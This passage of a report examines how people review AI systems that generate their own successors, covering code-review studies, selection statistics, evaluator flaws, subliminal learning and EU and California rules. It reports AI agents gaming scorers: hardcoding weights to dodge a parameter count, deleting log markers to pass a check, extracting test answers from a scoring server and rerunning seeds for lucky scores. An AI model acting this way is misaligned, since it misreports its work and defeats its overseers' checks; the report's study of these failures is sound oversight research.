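Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI effort substitutes for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. To see what this implies, suppose that AI effort A and human effort H both start at 1 and matter equally. The standard formula for output with this elasticity is

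output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. These percentages are not a forecast, because they rest on equal weights for AI and human effort, which are an assumption made for this example. As in Amdahl's law, the part that stays fixed, here human effort, limits the total gain. Human effort includes more than review, so we can't use the estimate to work out how much of the gap is due to reviewers.

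### Public projects, where review increased

On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, human review of AI-written changes has become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents in mid-2025 received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14 per cent, about the same as for pull requests written by people. Two of these researchers also worked on the company study, so the contrast between the two studies' results is unlikely to come from rival groups with different views of AI.

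The two trends can both be true. Public projects were merging a lot of agent-written code unchecked and then became more careful. The company began with people reviewing nearly everything and cut back on review as volume tripled. The GitHub figure also covers only merged agent-written changes, while the company figure covers all its pull requests. An organisation's starting point and workload seem to matter at least as much as its use of AI.

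The GitHub result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 per cent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the changes was the developer who had asked the agent to write them. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Agent-written changes receive more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Someone who launches an automated search for better agents and then approves the winner is in the same position. They are a person in the loop, but they are judging the result of a project they were already committed to.

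Agarwal and colleagues also contrast their finding with work by Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. To understand such conflicts, Agarwal's group collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads and used AI to help analyse 3,100 of them. From these they built a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them, such as the effect of review load on how thoroughly people read. Their main claim is that a team's expertise and how it organises review, rather than AI, determine whether review improves or decays. Their evidence is what practitioners write, which may differ from what they do, and some of the posts may be AI-written. Still, their hypothesis fits the measured cases better than the idea that more AI always means less oversight.

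### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic is closer than any of these companies to having AI help build its successors. It stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

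Anthropic reported all of these figures itself, as well as the eightfold rise in its engineers' code output mentioned earlier, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the index. An eightfold increase in code also doesn't mean an eightfold increase in useful work. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites a much smaller Anthropic figure, a 67 per cent rise in pull requests per engineer per day as the company grew. The two figures may cover different periods, and pull requests may have become larger, so they don't necessarily conflict. But they would lead an outsider to very different estimates of the load on Anthropic's reviewers.

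None of the figures shows what share of changes a person examined or how long the examination took. When Claude writes four-fifths of the code, people might read every line or almost none of it. The index has a similar gap. "Leading" a piece of research under supervision means directing the work, but supervision could mean anything from checking each experiment to reading a final summary.

Companies that sell development tools also publish figures, which are best treated as leads. CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests code, analysed 28 million of its customers' runs. O'Reilly reports that activity rose by 59 per cent while the amount reaching the main code fell by 7 per cent for the median team. The success rate of builds fell to 70.8 per cent, the lowest in five years. CircleCI's customers aren't a random sample of software teams, and the company benefits when teams worry about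 testing. If the pattern holds more widely, though, some of the extra code is failing automatic checks, so human review is not the only obstacle to releasing it.

### From code changes to model variants

The evidence from code review applies most directly to variants that are themselves code. When an AI system rewrites an agent's tools or instructions, the change can arrive as an ordinary pull request, and the people who approve it face the same pressures as the reviewers in these studies. The main difference is that a fault they miss in an agent can affect the next versions it writes.

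At the company in the first study, the median pull request had 61 changed lines by April 2026, which a developer can read in one sitting. Nobody can read a retrained model's weights that way. A laboratory could have a person look at every new model's test scores and report 100 per cent human coverage while learning little about how the models behave. Coverage and written comments are already imperfect measures for code review, and for models they would need to be replaced with something like the range of behaviour tested and the time spent investigating surprising results.

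A low revert rate would also be much weaker evidence of quality for AI models than it is for code. Faulty code often breaks something that users notice, and undoing the change usually stops further harm. A model that behaves dangerously only in rare circumstances could stay in use for months. If by then it had written training data for later models or helped design them, withdrawing it would not undo its influence on them.

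Released models are also less worrying because there are fewer of them to review. The company in the first study handled about 7,000 pull requests a month on average, and no laboratory releases anywhere near that many models. A laboratory can spend weeks reviewing each release, which would make silent approval much harder to excuse. This is less reassuring for the far more numerous variants that an automated search creates and builds on internally, because nobody may have planned to review them.

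The code studies give reason to expect that overloaded laboratories will review less closely or more slowly, but their percentages can't be used as estimates for AI models. To measure the effect directly, researchers would need laboratories' records of how many variants they promoted, how many of those a person examined, and how long each examination took.

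## Why checking only the best candidate can fail

A developer who generates 10,000 candidates may want to use only one. If an automated evaluator ranks them all and a person reviews only the winner, the review takes the same time however many candidates there were, and no backlog forms. FunSearch's researchers did much the same when they read a winning program but not the others. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents run experiments in alignment (research on making AI systems act as people intend). They report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with such ideas would have.

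The best argument against worrying about the number of candidates is that people need to check only the best one. This argument holds where a computer can fully check the result, as with cap sets. Elsewhere, it holds only if the developer promotes no other candidate, the winner is no more likely than the others to be flawed, its high score comes from quality rather than luck, and the reviewer can see any flaws it has.

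### How volume affects the chance of a flawed winner

Suppose that 2 per cent of candidates have a serious flaw, and that 5 per cent of the flawed candidates and 10 per cent of the sound ones pass the tests. Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 are flawed, and 10 of those pass. The other 9,800 are sound, and 980 of those pass. About 1 per cent of the passing candidates are therefore flawed.

If the flaw has no effect on the score, the winner is as likely to be flawed as any other passing candidate. This risk stays at about 1 per cent no matter how many candidates the generator makes.

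Now suppose that any flaw that gets past the tests also lifts the score above that of every sound candidate. The winner is then flawed whenever at least one flawed candidate passes. Each candidate has a 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 chance of being flawed and passing, so the chance that the winner of N candidates is flawed is

1 − 0.999^N.

Many real flaws probably fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table shows a case where the passing candidates' scores follow a bell curve and a flaw adds one standard deviation, enough to lift an average candidate above about five-sixths of the sound ones.

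| Effect of the flaw on the score | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Adds one standard deviation | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Beats every sound candidate | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

The middle row rises because the winner of a larger search has a higher score, and flawed candidates are more common among high scores. The row would rise more slowly if very high scores were more common than a bell curve implies. If a flaw instead lowers the score, as a bug that crashes the program usually does, a larger search makes the winner less likely to be flawed.

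Promoting more candidates also increases the risk. Even if flaws do not affect the score, a developer who promotes 100 passing candidates instead of one has about a 64 per cent chance of promoting at least one flawed candidate. In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, every agent that becomes a parent adds to the number promoted.

The figures in the table are for a winner that nobody has reviewed. If a reviewer catches 80 per cent of serious flaws and calls off the promotion on finding one, the chance of adopting a flawed candidate falls to a fifth of the figure shown. But a reviewer who rejects the winner will often move on to the runner-up. In the bottom row, a search of 10,000 candidates puts an average of ten flawed ones at the top of the list, and the reviewer has to catch all of them to reach a sound one. The chance of accepting a flawed candidate from a search of N is then 1 − 0.9998^N,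 which is 2 per cent for 100 candidates, 18 per cent for 1,000 and 86 per cent for 10,000.

This assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent. If all ten candidates have the same flaw, a reviewer who spots it once will probably spot it in the others, and one who can't recognise it will accept the first candidate. If the reviewer rejects the top candidate, something may be wrong with the evaluator, and it makes more sense to investigate the evaluator than to try the next candidate.

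### Winners that exploited the scorer

How often flaws raise scores depends on the task. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that worked on fourteen problems in mathematics, computing and astronomy. Of 104 recorded attempts, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from. Eight of those 39 improved wholly or partly because of a scoring fault that Ganesan later fixed.

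One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers. Within two and a half minutes, an agent had apparently reduced the network to a single parameter. But it had rewritten four weights as constants in the program, where the scorer didn't count them, so the network still had five parameters.

Eight in 39 comes from a small sample, one operator chose the tasks, and five of the eight involved a single astronomy problem. A miscounted parameter is also much less serious than a dangerous model. But the cases show that exploits turn up among the winners because they raised the score.

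Lo and Zhao recall a case that fits the bottom row of the table more closely. A descendant agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by removing the log markers the check relied on.

A reviewer may still catch such exploits by reading more than the score. Ganesan's agents gamed the scorer in four incidents. In two of them, the agents described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores.

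Reviewing the winner cannot help when the evaluator ranks a good candidate too low. In one of Ganesan's runs, an AI agent wrote the scoring rule for a search for smaller sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order, and entered the scale backwards. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored about 0.45, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.36. None of the system's automated checks detected the error. The search didn't find a valid network of 179, but if it had, the final report would have described a worse network that scored higher.

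A test can also be too coarse to detect a flaw. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. All ten winning methods passed, yet all ten lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. That test had only 200 prompts, so the evaluator could reliably detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but probably not all ten. A reviewer who saw only one winning method and its passing result would have had no reason to suspect a pattern.

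### The winner's curse

A test score reflects both real quality and luck, and choosing the highest score selects for both. The winner will therefore usually do worse on a second test, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

Suppose that every variant of a model would answer 70 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and each takes a test of 200 questions. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts a score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest score will average about 75 per cent among 10 variants, 78 per cent among 100, and 82 per cent among 10,000, even though all the variants are equally good. In practice, variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores move together and the effect is smaller.

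When the variants really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality and luck both follow bell curves,

expected real share of the lead = spread of quality² ÷ (spread of quality² + spread of luck²).

If the standard deviation is 2 points for true scores and 3.2 points for luck, about 28 per cent of a candidate's lead over the average is real. A winner that scored 10 points above average is probably about 3 points better than average. It is still the best choice available, so the winner's curse mainly inflates the estimated gain. This matters when a 10-point gain would justify the successor's higher running costs or new risks but a 3-point gain would not.

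Yueh-Han and colleagues make this point about their own results. They compared their agents' best method for each misbehaviour with ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' methods did better. But the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it was biased upwards, and the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas.

Agents can also exploit luck deliberately. A monitor in the same study flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score. This was the only kind of cheating the monitor found that ever worked, and one lucky rerun reached the top three on the study's leaderboard.

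A developer who has chosen a single winner can correct for the winner's curse with little extra testing. They retest that candidate on questions they didn't use to choose it and replace the old score with the new one, without retesting the other 9,999.

A successor can look better through luck even without a large search. Ganesan's system can rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes, but it adopts a new version only if that version passes a gate the system cannot edit. After the first 16 runs, the system wrote itself four pieces of advice, such as not to repeat searches already recorded in earlier notes. On one set of tasks, the version with this advice scored 0.944, against 0.927 for its parent. On a second set, held out as a check, both scored a perfect 1.000. Ganesan ran the comparison with only one random seed and judged the gain to be within noise.

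The gate rejected this successor because it cost 2.02 times as much as its parent, above the limit of 1.5. It would have passed on scores alone, since the gate only requires a new version to score no more than 0.03 below its parent. This rule protects against obvious harm but lets through changes that do nothing, and a lineage could accumulate many of them. The held-out tasks could not have revealed an improvement because the parent already had full marks. Because a large gain can be suspicious, the gate also holds any new version that gains more than 0.3 until a person examines it.

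### A test set that wears out

Once a developer has used new questions to choose between candidates, the scores on those questions partly reflect that choice. Researchers therefore use a validation set repeatedly for choosing and save a separate test set for a final measurement. If an automated search can request a score on the test set at any time, the test set becomes a validation set.

The agents that Wen and colleagues studied did exactly this. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the experiment in April. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. It is a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was

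performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score after training on correct labels − weak teacher's score).

A value of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of judging which of two chat responses is better, and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

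The agents couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made their test set a validation set. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models from many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.

Agents also used the server to extract answers by changing only one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. When each question has only two possible answers, this reveals one answer per extra submission, so 200 submissions could reveal every answer on a 200-question test. The agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of.

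Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and kept using the tricks.

Luck and leaked answers are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught gaming the test. Better evidence comes from datasets the search had not optimized for. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on a maths task and 0.47 on a coding task, the latter still about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. A reviewer who saw only the two methods' chat scores would have had no warning of this difference.

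Anthropic then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on small models, so the method that recovered 0.97 may not have been tested on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspect the trial failed because they tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to rely on peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

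Anthropic suggested that agents should test their ideas on several kinds of data during the search, and the later study by Yueh-Han and colleagues did something close to that. Each method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. That benchmark could then no longer serve as the final test, so they tested the chosen method on a separate set of open-ended audits that had played no part in any choice.

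The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The audits also showed improvement in almost every case, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over. This is good evidence that people can often trust the winner of a large search on the qualities they have measured, provided they have several independent measurements and save one for a final check.

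The same study has a more encouraging result for large models, though from a weaker test. Claude Sonnet 5 worked out how to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and its best attempt scored 65 per cent on the audits, against 72 per cent for the released model. This time, however, the agent was optimising against the audits themselves, and it made more than 50 attempts.

### Searching harder for the wrong thing

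Fresh questions don't help if the test measures the wrong quality. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem in reward models, which learn to score a system's outputs and then guide its training. According to Lo and Zhao's summary, they found that optimising harder against a reward model can widen the gap between measured reward and true quality. The A-Evolve-Training run described earlier showed a similar gap, as it reached record scores on an internal metric while its result on the external target did not change.

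The risk may be greater when a system judges its own work. In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model generates, evaluates and revises its own work, it brings the same learned assumptions to every step, so its feedback can reinforce its errors. In their experiment, the model chose its own training examples, but a stronger outside model assessed the final results, and neither the agents nor the optimiser could see its judgements. Over two rounds of training, the improved model's win rate against the original rose from 53.9 to 69.9 per cent. The model therefore made real progress despite evaluating itself, though only an outside judge could establish that.

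Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to work out how much a larger search adds and what it does when the target is wrong. Each member of a large population chooses between two actions, picking the first with probability f. The first action succeeds with probability p and the second succeeds otherwise. The population grows fastest when f equals p, and the growth it loses in each generation by using a different f is

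loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The environment then changes, and the best value moves from an old p to a new one. In each generation, an agent creates n variants, and each closes a random share of the remaining distance to the target, between 0 and ρ. A low ρ means a hard problem, where even the best attempt makes limited progress. The evaluator picks the closest variant, and learning then closes a further share λ of what is left. In the long run, the loss shrinks exponentially at the rate

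−2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G,

where G is the average gain from choosing the best of n variants.

On the easiest problems, where ρ is 1, G equals 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. It keeps growing as variants are added, but slowly, from 2.9 with 10 variants to 9.8 with 10,000. On harder problems G has a ceiling. When ρ is 0.5, one variant gives a G of 0.31, and no number of variants can raise it above 0.69. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of this case, cutting the loss to 1 per cent of its starting value took 22 generations without search, 6.2 with one variant per generation, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty.

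An agent that cares only about speed should still make as many variants as it can, because each one helps a little. An agent that also cares about cost should stop much earlier. If learning costs 1 unit per generation and each variant costs c, the total cost is roughly proportional to

(1 + cn) ÷ (−2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G).

With c at 0.05 and λ at 0.1, the best number of variants is nine when ρ is 1, five when it is 0.5 and three when it is 0.2. When ρ is 0.005, it is best not to search at all. Better learning also reduces the best number, and it rises when search takes fewer resources. If c falls to a hundredth of its value, the best number on the easiest problems rises from nine to about 360. The formula leaves out the work of human review, so an agent that follows it will make more variants when generating them takes fewer resources, regardless of the effect on reviewers.

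Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. The measured loss falls just as fast as before, and more variants still speed it up, but the behaviour settles on the evaluator's target instead of the right one. Their formula for the loss shows how much this depends on where the wrong target lies. Suppose that f starts at 0.4 and the right value is 0.6:

- If the evaluator's target is 0.5, the true loss falls by about three-quarters and then stops falling. The search has helped, though it can't finish the job.
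- If the target is 0.7, the true loss falls until f reaches 0.6 and then rises again. Stopping early would be better, and a faster search leaves less time to do so.
- If the target is 0.3, the behaviour gets worse from the start, and the true loss ends up 2.4 times as large.

The evaluator would report steady progress in all three cases.

The model treats behaviour as a single number and assumes that variants always move towards the target. It also assumes that the evaluator picks the closest variant without error, which rules out the winner's curse and false passes. The number of variants, the learning rate, the difficulty and the target stay fixed across generations. Nobody has fitted the model to data from AI systems. The wrong-target result follows almost directly from the assumption that search and learning both move towards the evaluator's target, so the model is useful mainly for calculating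 how quickly they get there and how little a larger search adds on hard problems.

In the model, the population eventually recovers from a wrong target because a second lineage keeps the right behaviour throughout and outgrows the one that follows the wrong target. This happens because growth depends on real outcomes rather than on the evaluator's score. The correction is slowest when the target is only slightly wrong. With a target of 0.5, one variant per generation, λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the measured loss falls by about 56 per cent a generation in the long run, while the population's true loss falls by about 4 per cent. The correction also requires the second lineage to survive, and a developer who deletes the parent whenever a candidate beats its score may have no such lineage left.

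## When a successor needs a fresh review

Developers need a rule for deciding which changes are significant enough that the parent's approval no longer covers the successor. If every successor needed a full review, a lineage could advance only as fast as people could examine it. But without any new reviews, one approval would cover every descendant of the approved system, however different it became.

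*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. It compares the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same one after its owners replace every part. A reviewer only has to decide whether the change could have altered the verdict on the parent model.

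### Three ways to measure a change

The size of the developer's change is the easiest to measure, for example by the computing power spent on retraining or the number of lines of code altered. These figures are available before anyone tests the successor. Measuring the change in behaviour requires running the parent and the successor on the same tests. Measuring the change in risk requires estimating how likely the successor is to cause harm, and how serious that harm would be, in the setting where people will use it.

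The three criteria can give different answers about whether a successor needs a fresh review:

| Change | Amount changed | Behaviour changed | Risk changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small fine-tune removes a safeguard | No review | Review, but only if the tests include requests the model should refuse | Review |
| A large retraining leaves behaviour alike | Review | No review | Probably a short review, aimed at rare failures |
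| An unchanged model gets a new tool | No review | Review, but only if testers run the model with the tool | Review, if the tool makes serious harm possible |

Suppose that a few hundred training examples stop a model from refusing to help with weapons. This training takes very little computation, so a rule based on the amount of change would not require a fresh review. Behavioural tests might not trigger one either, because the model has become more willing to help but no more able. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour measuring behaviour through a capability profile, a set of scores for broad abilities. They acknowledge that a model's propensities and therefore its risk can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave how to measure propensities to future work.

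A developer may also retrain a model at great expense and get almost the same behaviour. A rule based on computing power would demand a full review here. Behavioural tests would suggest that a short one is enough, provided that they compare individual answers as well as total scores, since two models can both score 70 per cent while getting different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

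CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

On questions with four options, two unrelated models that each score 70 per cent would give the same answer about 52 per cent of the time. If a parent and its successor with those scores agree on 90 per cent of the questions, CAPA is 0.79. It would be 1 if they always agreed and 0 if they agreed only as often as unrelated models. Reviewers could treat a low CAPA with an unchanged total score as a warning that retraining had changed the model more than the score suggests.

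Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to comparing models' answers when deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because the comparison covers only the chosen questions. This limitation matters less to a safety reviewer who mainly wants to know about one dangerous subject.

An unchanged model needs a fresh review when it is given a new tool, because tests of the model alone don't show what it can do with that tool. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety rules focused on models become less effective as more of an AI system's ability comes from what developers add to the model. One example is Big Sleep, in which Google DeepMind connected an LLM to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep became the first LLM agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw that the program's makers don't yet know about. Using more computing power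 when a model runs can also increase its ability, and one such technique brought a model with 4 billion parameters level with much larger reasoning models. An approval therefore has to cover the model together with its tools, permissions and computing budget.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), considers a company that lowers the score applicants need to be shortlisted by its recruitment system. Changing this setting may change the risk, even though the code and training data stay the same.

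Risk is the right criterion in principle, since it is the only one that treats all three cases sensibly. But measuring the change in risk can take most of the work of a review, so developers need warning signs that are easier to check. They could reasonably have a person review a successor whenever the change touches a safeguard, a tool, a permission or the source of the training data, however small the change, and use behavioural tests to decide which other successors need review. They should rely on a record of what changed, because the generator's own description may be wrong.

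### Small losses over a lineage

Any of these criteria can fail if developers compare each successor only with its parent. Suppose that an approved agent refuses every dangerous request in a test, and that the rule ignores a loss of up to 1 per cent from one generation to the next. After 50 generations, the share of requests that the agent still refuses could be as low as

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

All 50 successors passed, but the last one refuses only about 61 per cent of the requests. Ganesan's gate has the same weakness. It allows a drop of 0.03 per promotion, so ten promotions could lower the score by 0.3.

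Losses build up this quickly only if every generation changes in the same direction. If each generation were as likely to gain 1 per cent as to lose it, the typical change after 50 generations would be about 7 per cent. But selection can push the changes in one direction. For example, an evaluator that counts every refusal as a failed task will favour variants that refuse slightly less in each generation.

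Each step is also hard to detect, because a loss of 1 per cent is often smaller than the effect of luck on a test of a few hundred requests. But a fall from 100 to 61 per cent would be obvious to anyone who compared the last version with the first.

The remedy is to compare every successor with a fixed reference, normally the last version that people reviewed in full. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the fifth generation in the example would still pass because it retains 95.1 per cent of the original refusals. The sixth would retain 94.1 per cent and would go to a reviewer.

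When several abilities change at once, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose adding up the differences:

distance from reference = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + …

Suppose a system has four ability scores, and each generation raises one of them by a point, in turn. Every successor is one point away from its parent, but the twentieth is 20 points away from the reference. Each ability has risen by only five points, so a rule based only on the largest change would trigger a review much later. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer summing the changes partly because the total grows over successive generations in this way. They do not say how large a distance should count as material, which they consider mostly a policy choice.

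In the sum, a gain in mathematics counts the same as an equal loss in any other ability. Safeguards therefore need separate minimum scores that improvements elsewhere can't offset.

Reviewers will also have to approve a new reference eventually, because a lineage that keeps improving will move outside any tolerance around a fixed one. If they accept a 5 per cent loss of refusals each time, ten reviews leave about 60 per cent of the original refusals. The drift is slower and people have seen each step, but the total loss is nearly the same. It would be safer to keep a safeguard's minimum at its original level unless someone explicitly decides to lower it.

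The comparison covers only what the tests measure, and it becomes less reliable as developers keep using those tests to select models. If a model keeps learning after deployment, there may be no separate successor to compare. Goemans and colleagues warn that such a model could drift into unsafe behaviour, either because users feed it harmful data or because it accidentally loses its safety training. Developers would have to repeat the comparison at regular intervals as well as whenever they promote a successor.

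### Traits that the training data does not show

A reviewer who reads only a successor's new training data could miss a material change, even if the data is harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported one way this can happen, which they called subliminal learning.

The main experiment in "Subliminal Learning" starts with two copies of one model. The researchers give the first copy, the teacher, a hidden instruction saying that it loves owls. They ask it to continue lists of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

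*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for some animals in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Other experiments have found it when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

The teacher and student normally have to share a base model, the model both started from. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The hidden instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly affects even its choice of numbers. A student with the same internal layout can best reproduce those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it was writing the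 numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. A student with a different base model represents the same concept differently, so training on the numbers does little to change its answers about owls.

Some traits do cross between base models in a related effect called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and filters remove any mention of the trait. Later studies found that the filtered answers still contain faint clues that people and AI judges can often spot, so phantom transfer may be a different process from subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found weak transfer between base models.

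Researchers disagree about how easily subliminal learning occurs in practice. Much of the argument concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The *rank* sets the size of that addition. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

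Feng and colleagues repeated the test but chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank. The peak at middle ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the smallest possible addition named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trainable. More data strengthened the effect, though full training needed orders of magnitude more data than low-rank training.

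This result is a problem for any rule that decides whether to review a successor by how much it changed, because the version with the fewest trained parameters picked up the most of the hidden trait. A developer who treated small LoRA updates as routine maintenance would exempt the kind of update that transmitted the trait most strongly.

Behavioural tests can also miss the trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the original model named the wolf 8.9 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, the student named it 50.4 per cent of the time when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but only 12.9 per cent when those instructions were blank. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered with their own name, "Qwen", when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

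Checking a successor only for its parent's known traits can also miss related ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits in each of three categories (cities, animals and colours), using teacher and student models with the same base model. The students also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, and their preference for these often increased more than their preference for the favourite itself.

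Successors are unusually exposed to this effect because they often start from the same base as their parent, and the parent may write their training data. The experiments described here mostly involve harmless preferences, and Blank and colleagues found that some traits did not transfer, so a dangerous trait might not spread the same way. But the evidence is strong enough that developers should not treat clean-looking data as proof that a change is immaterial. They should also record which model wrote the data, so that if that model later turns out to have a fault, they know which successors to test again.

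### Where the law draws the line

Legislators and regulators also have to decide when a successor needs a fresh review, and their rules are very different. We can compare them by imagining a laboratory that produces 300 variants a week.

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting the model, but does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) says this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

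If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier who exceeds the threshold becomes a new provider but has to document only the modification.

Almost none of 300 weekly fine-tunes by an outside company would use a third of the computing power that trained the original model. If each used 0.2 per cent, together they would use 60 per cent, but each would fall far short of the threshold when counted separately. A small fine-tune that removes a safeguard would also fall short, although it could meet the European Commission's broader description of a significant change in risk. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It adds that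 the guidelines are not legally binding, though it bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

The one-third test doesn't apply to a laboratory that modifies its own model. The Commission treats everything the provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so 300 in-house variants a week would not count as new models. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider has to assess that risk throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Those assessments could catch drift that a variant-by-variant rule would miss, but that largely depends on which promotions the laboratory considers key decisions.

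The Act has a stricter test for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A modification is "substantial" if the provider's initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. This test comes closer to measuring risk, and the initial assessment provides a fixed reference. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, and that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028.

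California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced general models) to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. That wording contains no number comparable to the Commission's one-third. Earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general update the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but the final version has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

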